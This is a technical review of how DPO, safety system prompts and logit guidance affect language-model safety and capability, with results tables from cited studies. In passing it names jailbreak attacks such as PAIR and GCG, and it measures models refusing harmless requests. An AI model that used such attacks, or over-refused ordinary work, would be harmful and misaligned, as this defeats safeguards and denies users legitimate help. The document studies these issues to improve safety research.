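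Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs do the damage. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's last internal states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

and it is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from general preference data. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred answers lost probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, an earlier candidate, did not predict the loss.

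For the refusal data, they adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Several earlier papers propose another fix, which is to add the preferred answer's negative log-probability to the loss. In the 10-token example, this would make the middle row worse than the last one. Adding this term also stopped the drop in refusals, but it raised them less than filtering did. Likelihood displacement may be mostly benign in general training, since DPO often improves instruction-following. It is much more serious in safety training, because the opposite of a refusal is a harmful answer.

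### What DPO changes inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 21.7 to 23.3. To explain the change, they looked at the model's neurons, of which each layer has thousands. A neuron computes a number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's internal state. They had already found neurons whose vectors make toxic words more likely. DPO barely changed the model's weights, including these vectors. The model had learned small offsets that kept those neurons less active, and reactivating them brought the toxic behaviour back.

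Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on four models and found it incomplete. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons accounted for DPO's effect, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. It reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

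The rest comes from tiny shifts across all the neurons. To measure them, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled comments to find a direction in the model's internal states that represents toxicity. After DPO, 52 to 58% of the neurons contributed less to this direction and the others contributed more, so the total fell modestly. Among the neurons that contributed less, those whose vectors point towards toxicity had become less active, and those whose vectors point away from it had become more active.

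They then imitated these shifts without any training, by editing the activations of the 55% of neurons that align most closely with the toxicity direction. The edit lowers activations by 1% for neurons that point towards toxicity and raises them by 1% for neurons that point away, with the signs reversed for negative activations. The table compares the original model, the DPO model and the edited model. Toxicity is a classifier's average score on answers to 1,199 provocative prompts. Perplexity is on WikiText-2, converted from the logarithms that Yang and colleagues report. F1 measures how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones, and higher is better.

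| Model | Toxicity (original / DPO / edited) | Perplexity (original / DPO / edited) | F1 (original / DPO / edited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 0.210 / 0.203 | 21.8 / 23.3 / 21.8 | 0.193 / 0.195 / 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.241 / 0.241 | 7.0 / 14.7 / 7.1 | 0.225 / 0.221 / 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.245 / 0.216 | 100 / 172 / 96 | 0.231 / 0.228 / 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.191 / 0.125 | 5.8 / 7.5 / 5.9 | 0.221 / 0.223 / 0.202 |

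DPO doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B, while editing reached the same toxicity with almost no increase. However, DPO left F1 scores nearly unchanged, and editing lowered all four. The comparison also favours editing, because Yang and colleagues chose its settings by how well they competed with DPO on these measures. Gemma's perplexity before any training was 100, higher than that of the much older GPT-2. This suggests something odd in the measurement, so only the changes within each row are very informative.

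In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, they copied only the activation shifts that reduce toxicity and left out those that increase it. This gave 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity with no rise in perplexity, although F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.207. In this model, the rise in perplexity under DPO therefore seems to be a by-product of other changes that DPO makes.

### Costs on general tests

Toxicity is only one kind of harm, and base models that continue provocative sentences differ greatly from chat assistants. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter chat models on 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe prompts, using standard DPO and their own modified version, balanced DPO. The safety average below is the share of safe responses to direct harmful requests from two test sets and to two automated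 attacks. The general average covers GSM8K, short factual questions, language tasks with deliberately misleading wording, and HHH, a test of recognising helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Model | Safety average (original / DPO / balanced DPO) | General average (original / DPO / balanced DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 79.6 / 83.8 / 88.8 | 57.5 / 57.5 / 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 57.8 / 71.6 / 79.5 | 50.5 / 48.8 / 48.8 |
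| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 66.8 / 76.8 / 80.5 | 39.1 / 39.5 / 39.5 |

Standard DPO made all three models safer on average, and its alignment tax was close to zero in Qwen2, slightly negative in Vicuna and 1.6 points in Mistral. Mistral's loss came from HHH, where its score fell from 94.6% to 88.7%, and the misleading language tasks, where it fell from 63.6% to 60.7%. Its GSM8K score rose slightly. Mistral's share of safe responses rose from 32% to 72% against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the harmful request. But it fell from 77% to 65% against GCG, which appends a computed string of characters to the request.

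In these tests, Zhao, Wang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal. They also did not assess the fluency of ordinary answers.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tracked perplexity. They drew five responses from the base model Gemma-3-1B to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and paired the least toxic response with the most toxic. They measured toxicity with a text classifier in one version, a single probe in another and a group of ten probes in a third. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. The share of toxic responses to 100 new comments fell from 23% to 11% with the text classifier, 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. With so few comments and a single training run, the differences between the three versions could be due to chance.

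Perplexity on held-out toxic comments rose from 39 to between 41.4 and 41.8. The training should make such comments less predictable, so the rise of about 6% hardly harms benign users. On WikiText-2, perplexity after training was 37.2 with the text classifier, 37.0 with one probe and 36.9 with ten. Wehner and Fritz conclude that general ability remained intact.

### A language the model barely knows

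DPO did much worse in Hausa, a major West African language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data translated from English. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, and then applied DPO. They ran both stages on 3,000 examples with human-corrected translations, and again on those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. They used Gemini, Google's language model, to judge the answers to 500 harmful and 200 benign prompts.

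| Model | False refusals | Helpfulness | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Supervised, 3,000 examples | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

After the smaller supervised stage, DPO cut false refusals from 0.405 to 0.110, but it lowered the linguistic quality of responses to harmful prompts from 0.238 to 0.023. DPO also lowered the quality of answers to benign prompts, from 0.20 to 0.14 after the smaller supervised stage and from 0.27 to 0.13 after the larger one, though Lemofouet and colleagues say they have yet to confirm these figures against their raw logs.

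They attribute the fall to DPO's loss function, which compares two answers but does not reward writing either one well. In the table, the DPO models ended up close to the original model on every measure, so DPO seems to have undone most of what the supervised stage taught. The DPO models were almost no worse than the original model, but they lost most of the fluency of the supervised model they started from. The original model and both DPO models also gave strikingly similar sample answers, all replying in Chinese when asked what the Hausa food *dahu* is. A resemblance this close could also come from a technical fault, such as losing the supervised changes when loading the DPO model.

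The experiment is only weak evidence that DPO caused the collapse in language. The safety scores don't help settle the question, because the judge rated every configuration as perfectly safe. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, one DPO model rambled about the shop's history. This counted as safe because it gave no usable advice, even though the model didn't refuse.

Adding the 7,000 machine translations improved the supervised stage considerably, but DPO's false refusal rate stayed at 0.110. Many of the added pairs contained two safe answers of different quality, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. Similar pairs were harmful in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

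### Perfect training scores, unchanged behaviour

DPO can also fail to improve safety. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts to make a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. The first two attempts were on the model's first generation. One used ready-made pairs and over-optimised without improving safety. The other paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had written, with β at 0.1. After 153 steps, the model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one in nearly every training pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four that it had trained on. The last attempt trained the second-generation model on about 28,000 pairs from other developers and did not make it safer either.

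A model can learn to rank answers almost perfectly without changing its behaviour. In the 153-step run, the average reward of the preferred answers rose by 0.85. If this figure includes the factor β, as is usual, their log-probability rose by 8.5, making them about 4,900 times more likely. An increase of that size would raise the probability of a refusal from one in a million to only 0.5%. The model had learned the distinction in the data, but compliance was so much more likely to begin with that refusals stayed rare. Menezes and colleagues add that the first token largely decides whether a model refuses, while the training score covers whole answers from the dataset.

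Supervised fine-tuning on refusals, which directly raises the probability of the refusal, produced the intended behaviour. The resulting model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 benign ones. Its accuracy on a test of following exact formatting instructions fell from 27.8% before the safety stage to 22.2% after it.

### β, training length and benign data

If 75% of people prefer one of two answers and the data reflect this split, the average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.75, which gives βΔ = log 3, or about 1.1. At β = 0.1, the best gap Δ is therefore about 11, and a larger gap raises the loss. Safety data rarely contain such disagreement, because the refusal is always labelled as the preferred answer. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

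In practice, the shrinking factor σ(−βΔ) and the decision to stop training keep the model from moving further from the reference model. The factor reaches 0.1 when the gap Δ is about 2.2/β, which is 4.4 at β = 0.5, 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. It follows from the loss that a small β combined with long training lets the model move very far from the reference model, while either alone has less effect. How much capability is lost also depends on the learning rate, the preference pairs and how many of the weights the training may change.

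The objective that DPO is derived from applies a KL penalty to every prompt in the distribution, but the DPO loss uses the reference model only on the answers in the training pairs. If all the training prompts are harmful requests, no term in the loss keeps the model's behaviour on benign prompts from changing, whatever the value of β.

The best evidence on benign data comes from supervised training. Menezes and colleagues kept their refusal examples fixed and varied the share of general instruction data in the mixture. With 10% general data, the model refused 32.4% of 34 benign prompts, and with 50% it refused 5.9%. Its refusals of 16 harmful prompts fell from 100% to 87.5%, a difference of two prompts. With 60% general data, refusals of benign prompts rose to 11.8%, which could be noise in so small a sample. DPO has a different loss, so the best proportion may differ, but a model trained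 with it also has to learn about benign prompts from data that contain few of them.

### Repairs

Balanced DPO addresses a mismatch between the two answers in a pair. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measure how strongly each answer depends on the prompt, using mutual information: the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its uncertainty with it. If the preferred answer has a value I⁺ and the rejected one I⁻, the two log-ratios in Δ get the weights

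λ⁺ = 2(I⁻)^a / [(I⁺)^a + (I⁻)^a]

λ⁻ = 2(I⁺)^a / [(I⁺)^a + (I⁻)^a]

with a set to 1.5. Training thus pushes less on the answer that the model already connects more closely with the prompt, so that it does not simply memorise that answer. A further factor keeps the overall size of the update close to that of standard DPO.

An experiment that split the training data in half by the size of this imbalance motivated the new weights. Standard DPO on the more imbalanced half opened wider gaps between the answers but produced less safe models, which is another reason not to trust the training score. With the new weights, average safety was 4 to 8 points higher than with standard DPO in all three models. General ability hardly differed between the two methods, so balanced DPO mainly improves safety for about the same loss of general ability. It did not reverse Mistral's loss. Preparing the weights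 added 0.4 hours to a training run of 1.5 hours.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, replace the comparison between the two answers with a separate loss term for each. They object that the factor σ(−βΔ) weakens the push towards refusal as soon as the gap is wide, even if the refusal is still unlikely. One of their terms trains refusal at constant strength, including after the first few words of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop partway. The other lowers the probability of the harmful answer and weakens as that probability falls. They report large reductions in attack success on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, particularly for attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer. To protect capability, a further term trains the model on ordinary instructions and their answers. This covers benign prompts, which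 DPO does not, but developers must choose how much weight to give it.

To correct for interference in the shared weights, Sun and colleagues compute gradients on a few small sets of general tasks, such as reasoning and coding, and build from them a set U of perpendicular directions. Each safety gradient g then becomes

g − U(Uᵀg)

For example, if g is (3, 4) and general ability depends only on the first coordinate, the corrected gradient is (0, 4). To a first approximation, a step of size η lowers the safety loss by η times the squared length of the gradient, so the correction cuts safety progress per step by about a third, from 25η to 16η, and leaves general ability unchanged. The correction removes the first coordinate even when moving along it would have improved general ability, so some possible gains are lost. It also protects only the abilities that the small task sets represent, and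 only for small steps, which is why the program recomputes the directions at intervals. The improvement in the combined averages for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 suggests that the correction is usually worth the slower safety training.

### Is the cost inherent?

Making a model safer does not always reduce its capability. With balanced DPO, Qwen2 gained 9 points of safety and Vicuna almost 14, while their general averages rose by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Differences that small are within the noise, but a loss large enough to matter would probably have shown up. The results fit the theoretical argument that a reward based only on safety does not push a model to change its responses to benign prompts.

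Reasoning models are a harder case. They lose some reasoning ability in safety training, which researchers call the "safety tax". Their answers run to thousands of tokens, so accumulated small errors matter more than on GSM8K. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being ruined, only 61% of 5,000-token answers stay intact, though a model that checks its own work will recover some of the others. The correction in *SAVeR$^2$* protects reasoning but reduces safety somewhat when the gradients conflict severely. General tests with short answers, like most of those in the balanced-DPO experiment, might miss this loss of reasoning ability.

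DPO makes small changes across the whole network, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They suggest that preserving language quality may inherently make safety shallow. On this view, a small loss of fluency or capability is partly a sign that training has left harmful abilities in place, where an attack or later fine-tuning can bring them back. Their editing results count somewhat against this idea, since editing reduced toxicity further than DPO in three of the four models with almost no increase in perplexity. But editing also lowered F1, and they did not test whether the edited models resist attacks.

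At the safety levels these experiments reached, a decline in fluency or capability seems avoidable in models of about 7 billion parameters, given distinct preference pairs, enough benign data and a language the model already writes well. The argument that some decline is unavoidable is strongest where the harmful and useful abilities are the same. A model that has truly lost the knowledge needed to culture a dangerous bacterium will also be worse at helping a microbiology student, whatever loss function it was trained with.

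## What does a safety system prompt gain, and when does it cost capability?

A safety system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model has learned, and its drawbacks end when the operator removes it. It can sharply reduce harmful answers, especially from models with little safety training. The usual drawback is needless refusals, because most safety prompts make a model more likely to refuse without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy can also fall, mainly when the prompt is long or interferes with the task's format.

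### How added text changes an answer

A model computes each token's internal state partly from the states of earlier tokens, through an operation called attention. The system prompt comes first, so it can influence every later token. An instruction to decline dangerous requests might raise the logit of "Sorry" at the start of an answer. Deleting the prompt restores the original probabilities because the weights haven't changed. An operator can use the prompt for some users and not for others, but loses this advantage if developers train the prompt's effect into the weights. Some forms of logit guidance run the model with two different prompts and compare the scores.

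A safety system prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions. *MortalMATH* (2026) tested models on maths problems from users who also described an emergency, such as a failed parachute. A system prompt that told the model to put the user's safety first made Llama-3.1 behave much more safely. The same prompt barely changed the behaviour of the strongest reasoning models, possibly because their training had rewarded solving the problem so heavily that this outweighed the instruction.

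Safety prompts come in several kinds:

| Kind | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | A few sentences | Be helpful, honest and harmless, and refuse unsafe requests briefly |
| Principles | General values to weigh | Put harmlessness first; ask when the user's intent is unclear |
| Detailed rules | Specific duties and prohibitions | Refuse the unsafe part of a mixed request and do the rest |
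| Worked examples | Sample questions with good answers | A question about torturing a thieving friend, answered with sympathy and lawful suggestions |
| Rewriting | A reworded version of the user's message | An aggressive message about immigration, turned into a neutral request |

Rewriting isn't strictly a system prompt, but it also changes only the input.

### More refusals of both kinds

The clearest peer-reviewed evidence is in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* by Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024). They wrote 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that share a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They sampled 20 answers to each question from eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters, with and without a safety prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that drew a harmful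 answer and of harmless questions that drew a refusal. The safety prompt used for the table is Llama 2's official one.

| Model | Harmful questions answered (no prompt / prompt) | Harmless questions refused (no prompt / prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0 / 0 | 4 / 21 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 4 / 1 | 6 / 20 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 21 / 5 | 1 / 8 |
| Orca-2 | 54 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | 65 / 20 | 0 / 5 |
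| Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | 27 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67 / 12 | 0 / 2 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58 / 3 | 0 / 1 |

The top two models had already had extensive safety training, so the prompt could add almost no safety, and its drawbacks were greatest for them. The other six became much safer, with a few extra refusals.

Llama-2-chat's answers to ordinary requests also got worse. Its win rate fell from 66% to 47% on 100 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Among the other models whose scores can be compared, the largest loss was 7 points, and one model gained 3. In a sample this small, only Llama-2-chat's loss clearly exceeds the noise.

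Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations for the extra refusals. The prompt might help a model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might make it more likely to refuse. They took each model's internal state at the last token of the input and reduced it to two dimensions. Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a prompt. Adding one did not noticeably widen the separation, but it moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model refuses more often, a kind of shift that activation steering produces directly. This supports the second explanation, that the prompt makes the model more likely to refuse.

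They used this finding to build a better prompt. Their method, directed representation optimisation, adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Training moves harmful questions further towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, with a penalty for changing the rest of the model's internal state. On average across the eight models, compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, fell from 10.3% with the ordinary prompt to 1.4%. Refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 62.5% to 63.5%. Without the penalty, the win rate was 52.6%.

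A safety prompt therefore doesn't have to reduce one error by increasing the other. But nobody could have written this one by hand. When Zheng and colleagues converted the optimised vectors to the nearest words, they got almost exactly the original text. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have.

### Willingness to refuse and the ability to discriminate

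Signal detection theory, a statistical method from psychology, can separate these two effects in newer models. It treats a model as if it gave each request a danger score and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests. The second, c, gives the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily.

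In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety system prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe XSTest requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and its refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By these figures, d′, which measures how well the model separates unsafe from safe requests, rose from 1.34 to 1.50, while the refusal threshold c fell from 0.44 to −0.04. Lowering the threshold alone until the model refused 78.5% of unsafe requests would have raised refusals of safe requests to about 29%. The prompt did slightly better, but XSTest is small enough that the difference could be noise.

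In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the method to 13 models and 72 system prompts. The prompts had eight priorities, such as refusing, answering directly or asking for clarification. In every model, prompts that put refusal first gave a lower threshold than prompts that put answering first, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. Discrimination (d′) differed greatly between models but only slightly between prompts, and the prompts' effect on it varied from model to model.

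The 13 models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the pattern may extend well beyond small open models. But these three answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, compared with 850 for the ten open models. The automatic judge was also weak, since a human rater agreed with its final labels on only 69% of 105 answers from the three large models.

Prompts that put clarification first also raised the share of answers containing a clarifying question from 32% to 47%. Gupta and Tanwisuth count these answers as non-refusals, so refusal counts don't show when a user with a clear and harmless request has to ask twice.

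### Can a prompt replace safety training?

A student in a Harvard course on AI alignment tested whether a prompt could replace safety training. The student compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with little safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model with much more. Each model ran in eight configurations, one without a system prompt and seven with the possible combinations of three texts: a bare instruction, eight principles and about thirty lines of rules. Each run used 400 prompts from OR-Bench and 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The student repeated each run three times with newly drawn samples.

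Every system prompt greatly increased the first model's refusals of toxic requests. The best came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate, with about half as much over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset and a tenth to a fifth as much on its ordinary prompts. But RealSafe is easy to beat on over-refusal, since it refused 98 to 100% of the hard subset.

The design has serious flaws. The two models differed in more than safety training, since one had a Qwen base and the other a Llama base. The student also capped answer length, and the DeepSeek model often ran out of tokens before it finished its reasoning. In one case it had reached the right answer but ran out before stating it. The MMLU-Pro scores are therefore little evidence of capability. Both models did best with the bare instruction to answer concisely, which may simply have left them more tokens to finish. With only 50 hard prompts per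 run, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Measured over-refusal can also depend on the benchmark. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused safe prompts much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so a system prompt that looks well calibrated on one benchmark may not be on the other.

In the DeepSeek model, the bare instruction caused more over-refusal than the principles or the rules did. The student suggested that a model given little guidance errs on the side of caution. In a follow-up with three commercial models, the pattern did not recur in GPT-4o, and the best prompt differed between models. Principles gave the fewest refusals of hard safe prompts in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while detailed rules gave the fewest in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

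Gupta and Tanwisuth found the opposite pattern in a much larger test. They wrote each prompt at three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases. The average threshold fell at each step, from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, with no reliable change in d′. For a model with these average values, moving from the vague version to the one with a fallback would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80% and of safe requests from about 4.6% to 5.8%. Vagueness alone is therefore not a dependable sign of over-refusal, and the priority that the prompt set mattered more than its clarity.

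Telling a model what to return when evidence is missing can also lower its accuracy. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested models that answer questions from supplied documents. Every model was less accurate with this instruction than without it, probably because the models used the fallback even when the documents contained the answer. An instruction to refuse when in doubt could have the same effect, although the prompt tested here was not a safety prompt.

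### Worked examples

Examples in a prompt can substitute for a good deal of training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a prompting method for base models, which have not been trained as assistants. The prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general rules and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety of Llama-2-7B's answers to 200 malicious requests rose from 1.57 with a plain template to 4.29 with URIAL. Using eight examples roughly doubled the prompt's length and raised safety to 4.97, but lowered helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08 and depth from 3.88 to 3.68. Helpfulness and depth fell less for Mistral-7B, a stronger base model.

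URIAL also beat the official instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B in that evaluation, averaging 4.63 against 4.44. But Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL usually trailed instruction-tuned models on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, particularly on the second turn. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL raised the first-turn score from 6.52 to 6.99 but lowered the second-turn score from 5.68 to 5.55. Its examples show only single exchanges, so they may have taught the model a format that didn't suit a follow-up question. Two-turn examples brought the second-turn score back to 5.68, and in Llama-3.1-8B they raised it from 5.31 to 6.44. The written rules made little difference to the scores, but they might have a larger effect on safety, which MT-Bench does not test.

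### Tasks whose format the prompt disturbs

Few researchers have measured what safety prompts do to capability. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, counted 172 claims that evaluate performance but only 5 about the trade-off between performance and safety. One of the more direct tests is Florea's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction*, which tried two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The first puts a safety instruction and three examples in the style of URIAL before the user's message, choosing the examples according to the kind of toxicity that bothers the user most. In the second, a separate model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewrites the message to suit the user's sensitivities.

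The test messages came from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated the answers of chat models. An automatic classifier scored each new answer on six kinds of toxicity. Toxicity distance is the average absolute difference between these scores and those of the answer that the user had rated highest:

d = (1/6) · Σ_k |s_k(new answer) − s_k(preferred answer)|

| Model and method | Reduction in toxicity distance | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity of answers |
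|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | – | 63.6% | 42.5 |
| Llama, examples | 51% | 29.7% | 4.3 |
| Llama, rewriting | 24% | 36.9% | 4.9 |
| Qwen, unmodified | – | 72.4% | 3.3 |
| Qwen, examples | 31% | 70.4% | 2.9 |
| Qwen, rewriting | 16% | 42.2% | 3.0 |

Perplexity improved and accuracy fell in every case. The examples lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 2 points, within the noise for 1,000 questions, but they brought Llama's close to the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals cannot explain the loss, because Florea scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four option letters. Lost knowledge is also an unlikely cause, since the weights stayed the same. The cause is probably the format, because a single letter is an odd continuation after several conversations about sensitive topics. This seems to have affected Llama much more than Qwen.

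Llama's large improvement in perplexity is doubtful. The unmodified model's average perplexity had a standard deviation of 24 across the four samples of messages, so a few strange outputs may account for most of the difference. The toxicity result is more reliable but also limited. With the examples, only 57% of Qwen's answers moved closer to the preferred one. In Llama, the general safety instruction reduced toxicity by 41% without any examples. The MMLU test covered only the full version, so we can't tell whether the instruction alone would have lowered Llama's accuracy.

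Rewriting changed the meaning of some prompts. One MMLU question asked which functions the left half of the brain specialises in. The rewriting model turned it into "Which part of the brain is primarily associated with which functions?" and reworded the options, and Qwen then chose the wrong one. Rewriting can also reverse an opinion. One user wrote that gay people shouldn't get married, and the rewriting model, though instructed to preserve the user's intent, changed the message to say that marriage should be available to everyone regardless of sexual orientation. The main model then answers a view that the user does not hold, and neither toxicity distance nor perplexity would reveal the error.

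### Long prompts

A long list of rules is hard to follow in full. If a model obeys each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, it obeys all of 10 rules in 90% of its answers but all of 160 rules in only 20%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as a required first word or a ban on exclamation marks, and found that the share of fully correct answers fell as rules were added. A safety rule in a long list may therefore protect less than it would alone, and the other rules may compete with the user's task.

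Instructions can also interfere with one another. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a small study, found that a model solved a puzzle every time when given only a reasoning instruction, but in just 0 to 30% of attempts when the same instruction was part of a long commercial prompt. Other instructions in that prompt made the model state its conclusion before reasoning. The study did not concern safety, but a safety prompt that requires an opening warning or verdict could have the same effect.

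The largest loss of capability comes from robotics. *SafeManip* (2026) gave a robot-control model a short prompt to act conservatively or a longer one that listed specific safety constraints. The model's success rate fell from 43.9% without a safety prompt to 26.4% with the short one and 6.9% with the long one, while safety violations fell only from 71.8% to 69.4% and 65.1%. The result is exploratory, and *SafeManip* cautions that the effect may depend on the instructions used in training. Chat models train on much more varied text, so long safety prompts probably reduce their capability less.

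## What does adjusting next-token scores during generation gain and cost?

Logit guidance, unlike a system prompt, changes the next-token scores directly. In experiments on open models with up to 8 billion parameters, it has made toxic text much rarer. At moderate strength, perplexity usually rises somewhat and multiple-choice accuracy barely changes. The most consistent drawback is extra computation, because most versions run additional models for every token. Almost all of these experiments measured offensive language, so they are weaker evidence about dangerous requests, and few measured over-refusal.

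### The DExperts rule

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, proposed the rule on which many later versions build. It combines a base model B, which would normally write the text alone, with two helpers. The expert E is a model fine-tuned on acceptable text, and the anti-expert A is one fine-tuned on toxic text. At each step all three models process the same text so far and compute a logit for every token. The program then samples from

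new logits = z_B + α(z_E − z_A)

The rule multiplies each token's base probability by (p_E / p_A)^α and rescales the results to sum to one. The multiplier is greater than one when the expert gives the token a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

Suppose the base model has two candidate tokens, a polite one with a logit of 1 and an insult with a logit of 2. The difference z_E − z_A is +1 for the polite token and −1 for the insult.

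| α | Logit of the polite token | Logit of the insult | Probability of the polite token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 95% |

The same arithmetic also amplifies errors. Suppose two equally good tokens have equal logits, but the helpers happen to differ by +0.3 on one and −0.3 on the other for reasons unrelated to toxicity. At α = 2, the new logits are 1.2 apart, and the first token's probability rises from 50% to 77%. If the tokens are interchangeable, the text only loses variety. But if the base model rightly gives one token 80% and the other 20%, the same error against the better token lowers that token's probability to 55%. The perplexity of that choice, scored by the base model, rises from 1.65 to 2.34.

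Guidance can also make rare tokens too likely. At α = 2, a stray correction of +4 multiplies a token's probability by exp(8), or almost 3,000. Liu and colleagues therefore keep only the base model's most likely tokens before applying the correction, just enough for their probabilities to add up to 90%. This protects fluency, but guidance cannot help when every remaining token leads to harmful text.

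They tested the rule on GPT-2 Large at α = 2, with helpers trained on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Each method generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. The table shows how many prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored as toxic. They measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. Variety is the number of distinct three-token sequences divided by the length of the text.

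| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |

With large helpers, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, but human raters who compared continuations of 120 prompts found its text as fluent as unguided GPT-2's. The expert alone was hardly less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the helpers. The helpers also don't have to be built from the base model. The same ones steered GPT-3 Ada, a commercial model for which only the 100 most likely tokens were available at each step, and cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

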